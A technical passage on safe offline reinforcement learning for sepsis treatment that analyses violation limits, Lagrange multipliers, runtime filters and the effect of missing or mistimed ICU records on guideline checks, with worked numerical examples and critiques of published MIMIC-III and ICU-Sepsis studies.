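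The effect of a violation limit also depends on the length of a time step. Sun and Tang, in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, compared steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours and designed a way to translate actions between them for a fair comparison. A violation limit must also be converted between step lengths. When Liang and colleagues tried the same four lengths, the average stay had 48.7, 24.4, 12.2 and 6.3 decisions. A 10 percent limit therefore allows an average of 4.9 violations per stay with one-hour steps but only 0.6 with eight-hour steps.

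Whether this difference matters depends on the rule. Eight hours of untreated low blood pressure make up about 16 percent of decisions at either step length, because they count as eight violations with one-hour steps and one with eight-hour steps. A single sudden jump in vasopressor dose makes up 2 percent of decisions with one-hour steps and 16 percent with eight-hour steps. It therefore makes sense to set the limit per decision for violations that last and per stay for single events.

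### Clinicians' practice and clinical harm as grounds

One candidate for κ is the rate at which clinicians break the rules. Evaluators can count it directly, because clinicians' treatment produced the recorded states, so their recorded-state rate equals their treatment-course rate. The limit is also attainable, since clinicians' treatment already meets it.

However, this choice turns poor practice into a standard. For two of the four hazards that Festor and colleagues defined, the limits among patients at risk would be 2.5 percent for giving the highest vasopressor dose at high blood pressure and 54 percent for leaving very low blood pressure untreated. The 54 percent limit would hardly restrict the policy in the situation where guidance matters most.

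Even at equal violation rates, a policy and clinicians can also break a rule for different patients. A clinician may break it because of something visible at the bedside that nobody recorded. The policy doesn't have that information, so it may break the rule for patients for whom the rule was right.

Clinical harm is a second ground. Suppose each violation adds a probability h of serious harm, and clinicians accept an added risk of at most m per stay. For a stay of T steps, the limit per decision is then

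κ = m / (h × T).

If h is 1 percentage point and m is 0.5 points, the policy may commit half a violation per stay, so κ is 0.028 for 18 steps. If h is only 0.2 points, κ is 0.139. This fivefold difference comes from h, which designers can rarely determine from hospital records. If a designer did know the harm of a violation and its importance relative to survival, a fixed penalty in the reward would serve the same purpose as a limit.

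A designer can also limit the harm itself. *Policy Learning Under Constraint* (Fuentes, 2026) describes software that estimates treatment probabilities that maximise a clinical outcome while controlling adverse events. For sepsis, the adverse event could be a stroke or an irregular heartbeat, so clinicians could discuss the limit in terms they already use. However, the software would have to estimate from records how often a new policy causes a stroke.

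### Benefit curves and safety margins

A third approach is to train policies under several limits and plot estimated benefit against the violation rate. In the earlier example with ten patient groups, allowing violations in 10 percent of decisions adds 0.020 to the average value, the next 10 percent adds 0.012 and the last adds 0.005. The slope of the curve is the multiplier λ, because λ is the rate at which benefit increases as the limit is loosened.

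Someone still has to choose a point on the curve by deciding how much benefit justifies another violation, which is the judgement that a limit was supposed to avoid. But the curve can make some choices easy. If tightening κ from 0.20 to 0.10 loses almost no benefit, there is little reason to keep the looser limit.

When the curve is estimated from hospital data, the differences between neighbouring points may be smaller than the error of the evaluation method. The ranking of the points may also depend on the method, as it did in *Position*. A designer who chooses κ from the curve should therefore evaluate the chosen policy on patients whose data were not used to estimate the curve.

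The fourth ground is estimation error, which calls for a training limit below the rate that the hospital is willing to accept. One way to set the margin is to require

estimated rate + 1.645 × standard error ≤ κ,

which keeps the upper end of a one-sided 95 percent interval within the limit. For an acceptable rate of 10 percent, the estimate has to be about 9 percent or lower with 2,000 independent decisions, 8 percent with 500 and 6 percent with 100. The margin has a price. In the ten-group example, lowering the limit from 10 to 8 percent gives up a fifth of the gain from justified exceptions.

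The number of decisions in a database overstates the evidence, because importance weighting leaves a small effective number of patients for estimating the treatment-course rate. Liang and colleagues report an effective sample size of 5.8 with four-hour steps but do not give a unit, and either 5.8 patients or 5.8 percent of patients would be low. A margin for chance does not correct for bias. If the cost estimate misses half of all violations, the training limit has to be half the acceptable rate, regardless of sample size.

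These grounds work best together. The designer can reasonably start with the clinicians' violation rate for each rule, lower it where a review finds that most of their violations were unjustified, and lower it again to allow for estimation error. The benefit curve then shows whether the resulting limit lowers survival enough to justify reconsidering it.

### Giving the limit to the policy as an input

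Hospitals may disagree about the right limit, so a policy that takes the limit as an input would be convenient. Bai and colleagues trained such a policy, a Transformer, for control tasks. After every step, the program subtracts the cost just incurred from the target cost. For a sepsis patient with a target of two violations, the remaining target would fall to one after the first violation and to zero after the second.

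A target cost applies to each patient separately, whereas κ limits the average across stays. With κ set to 1.8 violations per stay, the learner can use none in one patient and five in another who benefits from them. With a target cost, the policy can't move unused violations to the patients who would gain most. A target of 1.8 would also lie between the values that the network saw in training if the cost is binary, because every recorded stay then has a whole number of violations.

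The designer still has to choose a limit before training. Bai and colleagues use κ as a reference level for updating the penalty coefficient, and they state that it doesn't fix the limit at deployment. A second reference level affects how much the network learns from each trajectory. The weight is

exp(αR) × sigmoid(γ(c_lim − C)),

where R is the trajectory's total return and C its total cost. In this formula, α and γ are settings for sensitivity to return and cost, and the sigmoid function rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Trajectories with costs well above c_lim contribute little to training. A user who later requests a much higher cost asks for behaviour that the training suppressed.

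The theoretical guarantee is too weak to help in intensive care. The bound on the gap between requested and actual cost is proportional to

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²,

where α now stands for the smallest share of recorded trajectories that match the request. H is the number of steps, and ε is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from a fixed prediction. With H = 18 and α = 0.10, the last two factors multiply to 3,888. Even if the constant of proportionality were 1, the bound would fall below 18, the most violations an 18-step stay can contain, only for ε under 0.5 percent. Patients' responses to treatment are far less predictable than that.

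The printed inequality also limits only how far the actual cost can fall below the requested cost. A safety guarantee has to limit how far the actual cost can rise above the requested one. Bai and colleagues describe the result as bounding the mismatch, which suggests that they intend to cover both directions.

When a hospital is interested in only a few limits, training a separate policy for each is simpler than training one adjustable policy. One complete training run of the system by Liang and colleagues takes about 11.5 hours, so policies for five limits would take less than 60 hours on the same hardware. Each policy would need its own evaluation, and so would each setting of an adjustable policy.

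### A constrained experiment on MIMIC-III

Liang and colleagues tested whether a richer description of the patient remains useful when the policy also has to follow guidelines. They compared a patient state that uses only structured data, such as vital signs and laboratory results, with one that adds clinical notes and information about when clinicians measured and documented things.

The data are 15,415 ICU stays from MIMIC-III, of which 13.2 percent ended in death. The policy chooses among nine actions, which combine three levels of fluid with three levels of vasopressor. The highest levels are more than 500 mL of fluid in four hours and at least 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine or its equivalent.

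The cost is 1 when an action breaks a rule based on the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines. The paper gives two examples of such rules:

- no high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids
- no continued aggressive fluids after the patient has stabilised

The researchers trained IQL on each version of the patient state, with and without the limit of κ = 0.10, and estimated each policy's value by FQE.

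| Policy | Violation limit | FQE value | Guideline violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | none | 0.528 | 7.9% |
| IQL, structured data | none | 0.591 | 18.2% |
| IQL, richer state | none | 0.679 | 13.1% |
| IQL, structured data | 0.10 | 0.582 | 7.8% |
| IQL, richer state | 0.10 | 0.662 | 5.3% |

Without a limit, both learned policies break the rules more often than clinicians do. The limit more than halves their violation rates and reduces their estimated advantage over clinicians by only 14 percent for the policy using structured data and 11 percent for the one using the richer state. The richer state by itself reduces violations from 18.2 to 13.1 percent. Liang and colleagues conclude that better state estimation and explicit constraints complement each other, and the table is consistent with that.

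Both example rules forbid giving too much treatment, so a policy that never gave fluid or vasopressors would break neither. A policy could therefore lower its violation rate by undertreating patients, and only the estimated value would penalise this. The paper doesn't define "adequate" fluid or "stabilised", and it doesn't list the remaining rules, which may include some against undertreatment.

### Whether the limit caused the result

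The limit of 0.10 is looser than the clinicians' own violation rate of 7.9 percent. Liang and colleagues give no reason for choosing it. A policy that used the full allowance would have broken the rules more often than the clinicians it is supposed to improve on. The claim that the constrained policies match or beat clinicians on compliance therefore depends on the violation rates they reached, because the limit did not require rates that low.

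Those rates are surprisingly low. Both unconstrained policies exceed 10 percent, so the limit should restrict them. By complementary slackness, an exact solution with a positive λ would use the whole allowance and end at 10 percent. The actual policies ended at 7.8 and 5.3 percent. Several causes are possible:

- The multiplier was too high when training ended. It may have been a fixed value, or it may have overshot and not had time to fall back.
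- The cost estimate used in training was higher than the true violation rate, so the algorithm kept raising λ after the policy had met the limit.
- Training limited one quantity and the table reports another. For example, a policy that gives a rule-breaking dose with probability 0.10 in every state exactly meets the limit. If the evaluation counts only the most likely dose in each state, the same policy has no violations.
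- The neural network settled on a policy that satisfies the limit but isn't the best one available.

Chance in the test sample is a less likely explanation for the 4.7-point shortfall with the richer state than for the 2.2-point shortfall with structured data. With 1,000 test stays, the standard error of a 10 percent rate would be at most about one percentage point, even if all decisions within a stay were alike.

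Dividing by 18 steps doesn't explain the shortfall either. If the table's percentages refer to actual decisions, the paper's formula gives the unconstrained policy with the richer state an average cost of roughly 0.131 × 12.2 / 18 = 0.089. That policy would already meet the limit, so the multiplier would not change it.

The published details can't separate these causes because Liang and colleagues do not specify how they set λ or what the cost average covers. Their table also gives single figures, without intervals or repeated training runs. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) trained their constrained policy with five random seeds and report a violation rate of 22.88 ± 0.94 percent. The two studies' rates are not comparable because Zhang and Mi used four rules from the 2021 guidelines and a different benchmark. However, their constrained policy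 had the lowest violation rate of the learning methods they compared and would still have failed a limit of 0.10, which shows that a designer can't borrow κ from another study.

The estimated loss from the constraint is also uncertain. With rewards of +1 and −1, the losses of 0.009 and 0.017 correspond to about 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points of survival, if we ignore discounting. The larger loss would mean roughly one extra death per 120 patients, which matters if it is real. For the unconstrained policy with the richer state, Liang and colleagues report a bootstrap interval of 0.673 to 0.686. The constrained value of 0.662 falls below this interval, but the interval accounts only for variation in the patient sample, not variation between training runs.

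The structured-data policy has an FQE value of 0.574 in the paper's main table, but the unconstrained structured-data policy in this experiment has 0.591. The paper doesn't explain this difference of 0.017, which is almost twice the apparent drop in value caused by the constraint. Measured against 0.574, the constrained policy's value of 0.582 would mean that limiting violations slightly raised the value. Training at three different limits with five random seeds each would show whether violations rise and fall with κ and how each reduction affects the FQE value. These 15 runs would take about a week at 11.5 hours each.

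## Average limits, hard rules and filters before treatment

A limit on the average violation rate does not control which patients the violations affect. *Rewards and reprimands*, from the University of York, describes a safety review that found the AI Clinician had no hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions. Festor and colleagues retrained the system with a penalty, but it still made most of the hazardous decisions the original had made, so a rule that a policy must never break needs a mechanism other than an average limit or a penalty.

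### Three kinds of limit

Let C_t be the violation cost at step t of a stay with T steps. A designer can limit violations in three ways.

| Limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average | E[(C₁ + … + C_T) / T] ≤ κ |
| Whole stay | probability that at least one C_t = 1 is at most δ |
| Every step | C_t = 0 at every step for every patient |

The whole-stay limit applies to the share of patients with at least one violation, so a stay with one violation counts as much as a stay with ten. An average limit controls this share only loosely. Over 18 steps, κ = 0.10 allows an average of 1.8 violations per stay, which is enough for every patient to have at least one. To guarantee δ = 0.05 through the average alone, the designer would need κ = 0.05 / 18, or about 0.003, which is far stricter than necessary if violations cluster in a few patients.

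To avoid this problem, the program adds a flag to the state that records whether the policy has already broken a rule during the stay, and assigns a cost of 1 only to the first violation. The expected undiscounted total cost then equals the probability of any violation, so the same multiplier can enforce a limit of δ on that probability.

### A grave rule broken within a 10 percent limit

Suppose 1,000 patients each stay for 18 steps, which makes 18,000 decisions. For 200 of the patients, MAP is below 55 for four steps. The policy treats 150 of these 200 correctly. The other 50 also have heart failure, and the policy gives them neither fluid nor a vasopressor at any of the four steps. It breaks no other rule.

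| Measure | Result | Limit of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations among all decisions | 200 of 18,000 (1.1%) | met |
| Patients with any violation | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | met |
| Violations among decisions with MAP below 55 | 200 of 800 (25%) | exceeded |
| Violations among those decisions in patients with heart failure | 200 of 200 (100%) | exceeded |

The policy leaves every patient of one kind untreated, yet uses only a ninth of what the limit allows. Since the limit doesn't bind, λ is zero and training applies no penalty that would correct this. Even a separate 10 percent limit for decisions at low blood pressure would let the policy leave 20 of the 50 patients untreated throughout. Limits for each patient group would help, but the designer would have to think of heart failure in advance, which a rule applied at every step doesn't require.

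### Why a limit of zero is not a hard rule

In theory, setting κ = 0 makes the limit apply at every step, because costs can't be negative and their average is zero only if every cost is zero. Training rarely achieves an average of zero.

One reason is that the estimated rate can never be below a limit of zero, so updates can raise the multiplier λ but never lower it. No policy can stay strictly below that limit either, which removes one of the conditions that normally justify the method.

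The form of the policy is another obstacle, because weighted imitation can make a recorded action less likely but never impossible. In the earlier example with two doses and β = 0.3, a penalty of 1.5 left a 5 percent chance of the rule-breaking dose. A penalty of 2.7 would still leave a chance of about one in a thousand.

Very large multipliers also magnify errors in the cost critic. With λ = 1,000, an error of 0.001 changes an action's score by 1, which is half the difference between the rewards for death and survival when those are −1 and +1. The choice between two compliant doses may then depend on noise in the cost estimate instead of on survival.

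A policy with no measured violations may still break rules. If it breaks none in 300 independent decisions, a true violation rate of up to 1 percent is still plausible at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### Removing forbidden actions

If a program can check the rule before it issues a dose, it can simply take rule-breaking doses off the list. Let A_ok(s) be the set of actions with C(s,a) = 0. The program sets the probability of every other action to zero and rescales the rest:

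π_ok(a|s) = π(a|s) / (sum of π(b|s) over all b in A_ok(s)), for a in A_ok(s).

If a policy gives a forbidden dose with probability 0.5 and two permitted doses with probabilities 0.3 and 0.2, the new probabilities are 0, 0.6 and 0.4. The zero depends only on the encoded rule and the recorded inputs being right, not on λ, the cost critic or the length of training.

The learner should also exclude forbidden actions when it estimates values. Q-learning has to take the largest Q(s′,a′) over permitted actions only, and IQL has to leave recorded actions that broke the rule out of the fit of V(s). In the two-dose example, V was 0.62. If the better dose is forbidden, the state is worth only 0.2, and a learner that still uses 0.62 will steer patients towards a state whose value depends on a dose they can't have.

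Removing forbidden actions works for rules about actions. It can't enforce "MAP must stay above 60", because that rule is about the patient's blood pressure rather than any single dose. The policy has to act early enough to keep MAP from falling to 60, and sometimes no available action will prevent it.

### Limits that hold state by state

Keswani and colleagues address costs on states by replacing the average with a maximum. They assign each state a number, h(s), which is −1 if the state is safe and 25 if it incurs a cost. The feasibility value is

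V_h(s) = smallest, over all policies, of the largest h reached from s onwards.

A state is feasible if V_h(s) is zero or less, meaning that some policy can avoid every future violation. One unsafe step in eighteen gives an average cost of only 0.056 but a maximum of 25, which additional safe steps cannot lower.

The learner estimates this value from recorded transitions. The target for an action is

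(1 − γ) × h(s) + γ × max(h(s), V_h(s′)).

If the current state is safe and the next has a feasibility value of 25, the target with γ = 0.99 is 24.74, so the decision that led to the dangerous state is also scored as dangerous. V_h is fitted towards the less hazardous recorded actions, using an expectile loss that mirrors the one in IQL.

When the policy runs, it generates several candidate actions, discards those with a predicted hazard above zero, and picks the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward. If it discards them all, it takes the one with the lowest predicted hazard. Keswani and colleagues state that this filtering reduces violations but does not eliminate them, because the hazard estimates come from finite data.

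Their results are for robot control and driving. The method met the cost limit in all 26 tasks, while constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ), the conservative method described earlier, exceeded it in 14. In the other 12, CPQ's return was no higher than that of the worst recorded episode. This matters for sepsis, where a policy could also meet a limit by doing very little. But the benchmark measures safety by average cost per episode, and the new method's average was as high as 9.1 in one task with a limit of 10. Training with a state-by-state definition of safety therefore did not make the policy safe in every state.

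### A simulator with known limits

ICU-Sepsis is a simulator in which researchers can check such limits exactly. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built it from the records of about 17,000 MIMIC-III patients, following the AI Clinician's design. It has 716 states, most of them clusters of similar patient readings, and the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Survival earns a reward of 1 and death 0, without discounting, so a policy's average return is its survival rate.

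If clinicians gave a dose fewer than 20 times in a given state, there is too little data to model its effect, so the simulator responds as if the policy had picked one of the more common doses at random. This keeps the model within the data, but it also means that a reckless dose does no more harm in the simulator than an average one. Choudhary and colleagues warn against drawing medical conclusions from the simulator.

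Because every transition probability is known, a program can calculate the chance of ever reaching a given kind of state instead of estimating it from simulated patients. For a fixed policy, let x(s) be the probability of any violation from state s onwards. This is 1 if the policy breaks a rule in s, 0 if the stay has ended, and otherwise the average of x(s′) over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. Solving these equations gives the probability of a violation during the whole stay.

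Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, applied this kind of calculation, called probabilistic model checking, to ICU-Sepsis. The software can also search over all policies for the lowest and highest possible probabilities. Under any policy, the chance of entering a state in the lowest quarter for blood pressure is at least 52.7 percent. For states with both a high SOFA score and high lactate, the minimum is 20.5 percent.

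No policy could meet a whole-stay limit of 10 percent on either condition in this simulator, so λ would keep rising throughout training. The method of Keswani and colleagues would class many patients as infeasible from the start, and in infeasible states its objective is to reduce violations, with no term for survival. Limits on actions are therefore easier to justify as hard rules in sepsis than limits on the patient's condition.

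### Learning with a penalty, then filtering

Zhang and Mi used both mechanisms together in ICU-Sepsis. The first stage combines CPQ with IQL and uses a multiplier to penalize violations of their four guideline rules. The second stage is a runtime filter that checks each dose against the rules before the simulator applies it, and changes any dose that violates them.

Over five random seeds, the filter lowered the violation rate from 22.88 to 0.41 percent and changed about 21 percent of decisions. The abstract reports a 97.2 percent reduction, but (22.88 − 0.41) / 22.88 is 98.2 percent.

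Survival before filtering was 78.4 ± 1.8 percent. The exact bounds from Gross and the reference policies from Choudhary and colleagues put this figure in context.

| Policy in ICU-Sepsis | Survival |
|---|---|
| Worst possible | 63.3% |
| Doses chosen at random | 78% |
| Clinicians, as estimated from the records | 78% |
| Zhang and Mi, before the filter | 78.4% |
| Best possible | 87.5% |

The learned policy does about as well as clinicians, but so does random dosing, because the simulator replaces rare treatments with common ones. So the result doesn't show that the policy learned anything useful about survival. Choudhary and colleagues obtained 79 to 86 percent from five standard algorithms, but those algorithms could train in the simulator for hundreds of thousands of stays, which an offline learner can't do.

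The abstract omits the wording of the four rules, the limit κ, the names of the other methods, the filter's fallback action and the survival rate with the filter on. The survival rate is the most serious omission because a hospital would use the filtered policy.

The remaining 0.41 percent also needs an explanation, because a filter that always finds a compliant dose would leave no violations of action rules. Perhaps some states had no compliant dose, or one of the rules concerned the patient's condition. Simulated stays last about nine decisions under random dosing or clinicians' treatment. If the remaining violations were spread independently over stays of that length, about 3.6 percent of patients would have at least one.

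A low rate in the simulator may not hold for individual patients either. Each clinical state represents a cluster by its average readings, so checking a rule produces the same result for everyone in it. A cluster with an average MAP of 67 passes a threshold of 65, even if it includes patients with a MAP of 58.

### What a filter does with a rejected dose

Computer scientists also call a runtime filter a shield. Gross gives the general form:

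- if the policy's action is in the safe set for the present state, carry it out
- otherwise, replace it with an action from the safe set

The designer of a shield has to define which actions are safe and what replaces an unsafe one. In Gross's experiment, an action was safe only if it was optimal for survival, and the shield replaced any other action with a randomly selected optimal one. This definition of safety doesn't use clinical guidelines, and it requires a complete model of how patients respond to treatment.

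A simpler filter caps the dose. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* describes a related heuristic for diabetes and sepsis that enforces hard constraints when the policy runs. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) argues against simple thresholds because patients tolerate different doses. A cap low enough to protect a frail patient may be too low for another.

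A filter can also face a state in which every dose breaks a rule. Take an 80 kg patient with a MAP of 52 and a CVP of 16 who has received 500 mL of fluid, and suppose the filter enforces three rules:

- give fluid or a vasopressor when MAP is below 55
- give no vasopressor before 2,400 mL of fluid
- give no fluid when CVP is 15 or higher

Withholding treatment, giving only fluid and giving only a vasopressor each break one rule, while giving both treatments breaks two. A filter that minimises the number of broken rules therefore ranks the first three options equally, even though withholding treatment leaves dangerously low blood pressure untreated.

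Ranking the rules by seriousness resolves the conflict. If the filter first requires treatment for very low blood pressure, it rules out doing nothing, and the order of the other two rules then decides between fluid and a vasopressor. The fallback used by Keswani and colleagues would choose the action with the lowest predicted hazard, but these predictions are least reliable in unusual states like this one. The conflict may also come from careless encoding, since the 2026 guidelines allow early vasopressors in unstable shock.

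Designers can check for these conflicts before anyone uses the system. ICU-Sepsis has 17,900 combinations of state and action, so a program can test them all. With hospital data, the program can list for clinicians every recorded state that has no compliant dose. If a conflict still arises during care, the filter should show which rules conflict and leave the decision to the clinician, because defaulting to an action such as "no treatment" without telling the clinician would also be a treatment decision.

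When MAP is missing, a filter that assumes the low-pressure rule doesn't apply may let the policy leave a patient in shock untreated, while one that assumes the rule applies may force a vasopressor on someone with normal pressure. The check therefore needs a third result, "cannot tell", which prompts staff to take the measurement. ICU-Sepsis supplies average readings for every clinical state, so the 0.41 percent figure doesn't measure how well a filter handles missing measurements.

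### Evaluating the filtered policy

A filter that changes one decision in five creates a new policy. If changes were independent across a nine-step stay, 88 percent of patients would receive at least one dose that the learned policy did not choose. Their later states would also differ, so the learned policy's survival rate of 78.4 percent doesn't apply to them. Without a separate evaluation, we know only that the filtered policy's survival rate in the simulator is between 63.3 and 87.5 percent, the range for all possible policies.

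Even when each replacement is correct, the resulting course of treatment can be poor. Suppose a policy gives no vasopressor to a patient with a MAP of 52, and the filter adds one. Four hours later MAP is 63, the rule no longer applies, and the policy stops the drug. MAP falls to 52 and the filter adds the drug again. Every decision complies with the rule, but the vasopressor goes on and off every four hours. This cycle may not appear in the recorded states, because clinicians would usually have kept the infusion running.

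Off-policy evaluation can account for the filter by using the action probabilities after filtering, but this may make the estimate less reliable. Suppose clinicians and the policy both give the fallback dose 5 percent of the time, and the filter moves another 30 percent of the policy's probability onto it. The importance ratio for that dose rises from 1 to 7, and two such decisions multiply a patient's weight by 49. In ICU-Sepsis, researchers can avoid this problem by calculating the survival rate under the filtered policy exactly.

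### Why the learner should still know the rules

A filter can enforce the rules by itself, so the penalty during learning may seem redundant. The final violation rate can't show whether it is, because the same filter would bring almost any policy's rate close to zero. Even filtered random doses would have few violations, and in ICU-Sepsis they might still match the clinicians' survival rate. A fair test would apply the same filter to a constrained policy, an unconstrained policy and random dosing, then compare survival and the share of decisions the filter replaced.

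The main argument for learning with the rules is that the policy can plan around them. A filter changes only the current action, so it can't undo an earlier decision that led to a forbidden one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unconstrained policy would withhold fluid at step 1 and start norepinephrine at step 2, with 85 of 100 patients expected to survive. The filter blocks the norepinephrine because the patients have had too little fluid, and gives fluid instead, four hours late. Perhaps 75 survive. A policy that learned with the forbidden action removed would give fluid at step 1 so that norepinephrine is available at step 2, and 82 might survive.

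Training a policy with the rules also gives some protection when the filter can't run a check, and it reduces how often the filter replaces the policy's choice with a fallback that nobody optimised for survival. Gross trained a policy with the shield switched on, and its calculated survival matched the best possible 87.5 percent. This is weak evidence for shielded learning, however, because training began by copying an optimal policy taken from the simulator. The analysis also found that the fluid dose from the previous four hours was the policy's most important input in 93.4 percent of states. If that record were late or wrong, the policy could choose a poor dose that the filter permits.

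The filter and the multiplier should not enforce the same rules in the same way. If κ allows exceptions to the 30 mL/kg suggestion but the filter forbids them, training uses up the allowed exceptions on patients who will never receive them. It makes more sense for the filter to block obviously hazardous actions, both in training and at the bedside, and for the multiplier to handle weak recommendations.

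## When measurements are missing or wrongly timed

Multipliers, cost critics and filters all apply the rules to recorded data, so a correctly encoded rule can still give the wrong answer. This can happen in three ways. A rule's inputs may be missing, such as fluid that an ambulance crew gave but nobody entered in the ICU record. The policy may lack information about the patient, even when the program that checks the rules has everything it needs. Events may also be assigned to the wrong time step, so that a treatment appears to come before the problem it was meant to treat.

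| Fault | Cost during training | Reported violation rate | Real safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing rule inputs | Wrong for the affected decisions | Too high or too low | The policy avoids some permitted treatments and keeps some forbidden ones |
| Incomplete view of the patient | Correct | Correct for the recorded states | The policy chooses poor doses that break no rule, or makes exceptions for the wrong patients |
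| Events in the wrong step | Attached to the wrong decision | Too high or too low | The policy learns a false link between treatment and response |

### False alarms and missed violations

Suppose a program checks a policy's choices at 1,000 recorded decision points, and 60 of the choices truly break a rule. Two gaps in the records distort the program's count of violations.

- Some patients received fluid before they reached intensive care, and their ICU records omit it. The policy gives 40 of them a vasopressor. They have had enough fluid, so the rules allow this, but the program counts 40 violations.
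- Some vasopressor doses are missing from the treatment history. In 15 cases the policy gives no vasopressor to a patient who was on a high dose, which breaks a rule against sudden changes. The program finds no earlier dose to compare and counts nothing.

| | Program counts a violation | Program counts none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True violation | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Compliant decision | 40 | 900 | 940 |
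| Total | 85 | 915 | 1,000 |

The measured violation rate is 8.5 percent and the true rate is 6.0 percent. With a limit of κ = 0.07, the policy meets the limit but appears to exceed it, so λ rises until training has removed 15 counted violations. False alarms and true violations receive the same penalty, and the learner often can't distinguish them because a patient with unrecorded fluid and a patient with too little fluid have the same recorded total. If the reduction falls evenly on the 85 counted decisions, about 8 true violations disappear and 7 patients lose a vasopressor that the rules allow. The 15 missed violations receive no penalty at any value of λ.

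A stricter limit makes this worse. With κ = 0, the policy would avoid all 85 decisions counted as violations, so its measured violation rate would be zero. But 15 uncounted violations would remain, and 40 patients would go without a permitted treatment. Training can also create new violations where records are incomplete. If abruptly stopping a vasopressor seems to increase the reward, the penalty discourages it only in patients whose earlier doses were recorded.

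The two kinds of error can also cancel out. With 15 false alarms instead of 40, the measured rate would be correct, although a quarter of the alarms would be false and the program would miss a quarter of the true violations. Clinicians therefore have to review individual decisions, including ones that the program passed. In the original example, they would find about 47 false alarms if they reviewed 100 alarms, but only one or two missed violations if they reviewed 100 passed decisions.

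### What to count when an input is missing

Suppose a rule requires fluid when lactate is 4 mmol/L or higher, and a policy is checked against it on another 1,000 decisions. Lactate is available for 800 of them, and the policy breaks the rule in 48. The other 200 have no current result, and the policy withholds fluid in 120 of those. Only 4 of these 120 patients actually have a lactate of 4 or more, because clinicians tend to repeat the test when they are worried. The last recorded value was 4 or more in 25 of the 120, but only 3 of those 25 patients still have a lactate that high.

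| Method | Violations counted | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|
| True count | 52 of 1,000 | 5.2% |
| Carry the last value forward | 73 of 1,000 | 7.3% |
| Treat unknown as a violation | 168 of 1,000 | 16.8% |
| Abstain | 48 of 800 | 6.0% |

Carrying values forward adds 22 false alarms here because it penalises the policy for not treating a problem that has already resolved. In patients who are getting worse, carrying forward an old normal value would instead cause violations to be missed.

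If unknown counts as a violation whenever the policy withholds fluid, the policy fails a 10 percent limit. It then learns to give fluid to patients without a lactate result, though 116 of the 120 don't need it under this rule. A cruder program might count unknown as a violation whatever the policy does. All 200 cases would then have a cost of 1 under any policy, so the violation rate could not fall below 20 percent and λ would rise throughout training.

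Abstaining, which leaves out the 200 decisions, gives a result close to the truth in this example, but it lets the policy break the rule in those cases without penalty. The report should therefore state that the program checked only 80 percent of decisions and give the range in which the true rate must lie, here 4.8 to 16.8 percent. A limit of 10 percent falls inside that range, so the records alone cannot show whether the policy complies. No training method can recover the result of a blood test that was never taken, but a filter used at the bedside can prompt staff to take the measurement.

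A reasonable compromise is to carry a value forward for as long as clinicians would still act on it, and then abstain. Treating an unknown value as a violation suits rules against extreme doses, such as a rule against the highest vasopressor dose when blood pressure is unknown, because the policy can comply by choosing a lower dose.

None of these methods helps with the unrecorded fluid in the earlier example. Unlike a missing lactate measurement, which leaves an empty cell, an unrecorded infusion looks the same as no infusion. Only another source, such as an ambulance record or an admission note, would reveal it.

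### Why a missing value carries information

Clinicians order more tests for patients who worry them, so a missing test is a clue to the patient's condition, which is called informative missingness. Liang and colleagues illustrate it with two MIMIC-III stays in which the sicker patient has a rising SOFA score, more frequent laboratory results and bursts of new notes. Across MIMIC-IV, patients whom staff monitored more closely were more likely to die in hospital.

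Filling each gap with the average value discards the clue that a missing result gives about how sick the patient is. If most lactate results come from sick patients, the average is high, and a stable patient with no result will look sicker than they are. Using this clue is also risky because it depends on local testing habits. If a hospital starts measuring everyone's lactate every four hours, a policy that learned to associate frequent tests with severe illness may treat stable patients too aggressively.

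### A patient state that uses the gaps

Liang and colleagues build a patient state from 16 vital signs and laboratory values, clinical notes and past treatment. For a missing value, the model moves gradually from the last result towards the average for that variable. In simplified form, for one variable,

estimate = d × last value + (1 − d) × average, with d = exp(−max(0, wδ + b)),

where δ is the time since the last measurement, and the model learns w and b from the data. If the last lactate was 4.0 and the average is 2.0, the estimate is 3.6 when d is 0.8 and 2.6 when d has fallen to 0.3. This is sensible for a state that also records how old the value is. It would be dangerous as an input to a guideline rule, because a patient with a lactate of 4.0 would drop below the threshold without anyone repeating the test.

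For each variable, the model also receives the time since the last result, the number of results so far, the share of missing entries, and how often staff measured the variable in the past six hours.

The model processes notes through two channels. One encodes the text. The other tracks whether a note exists, how old it is and how many notes staff have written recently, and the model uses this information to weight the text from 0 to 1. In MIMIC-III, the average weight was 0.81 when the latest note was at most two hours old and 0.24 when it was more than eight hours old. The time of day a note was written is also informative. Nurses wrote fewer notes at night, but 24.6 percent of night notes described an acute change, compared with 8.3 percent of day notes.

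The last component is a latent state, a set of numbers that represents aspects of illness nobody measures directly. At each step, the model predicts the next latent state from the current one, the current observations and the treatment given. Two patients with the same MAP may respond very differently to norepinephrine, and their earlier responses are the main evidence of that difference.

Liang and colleagues also offer a proof that the latent state must depend on treatment. Recorded observations stay the same whatever the policy recommends, so if the latent state ignored treatment too, changing an action would not affect later rewards in the calculation. That is true within a single recorded stay. But Q-learning compares patients who received different doses, and their next recorded states can differ because of those doses. It can therefore learn that one dose works better even if its latent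 state ignores treatment. The latent state's ability to remember how a patient responded is a stronger argument for using it than this proof.

### Which parts of the state matter

The controlled comparisons on MIMIC-III change the patient state and estimate the resulting policy's value by FQE.

| Patient state | FQE value |
|---|---|
| Last value carried forward | 0.488 |
| Decay of old values only | 0.508 |
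| Full model without missingness features | 0.548 |
| Full model without notes | 0.574 |
| Full model without the note-timing channel | 0.665 |
| Full model | 0.679 |

The gap of 0.191 between carrying values forward and the full model has several causes, since the full model also reads notes. The comparison without missingness features is more specific and suggests that the measurement pattern adds about 0.13. Note timing adds only 0.014. Notes help most when other data are old. Adding nursing notes raised the value by 0.026 when the last measurement was at most an hour old, and by 0.106 when it was more than four hours old.

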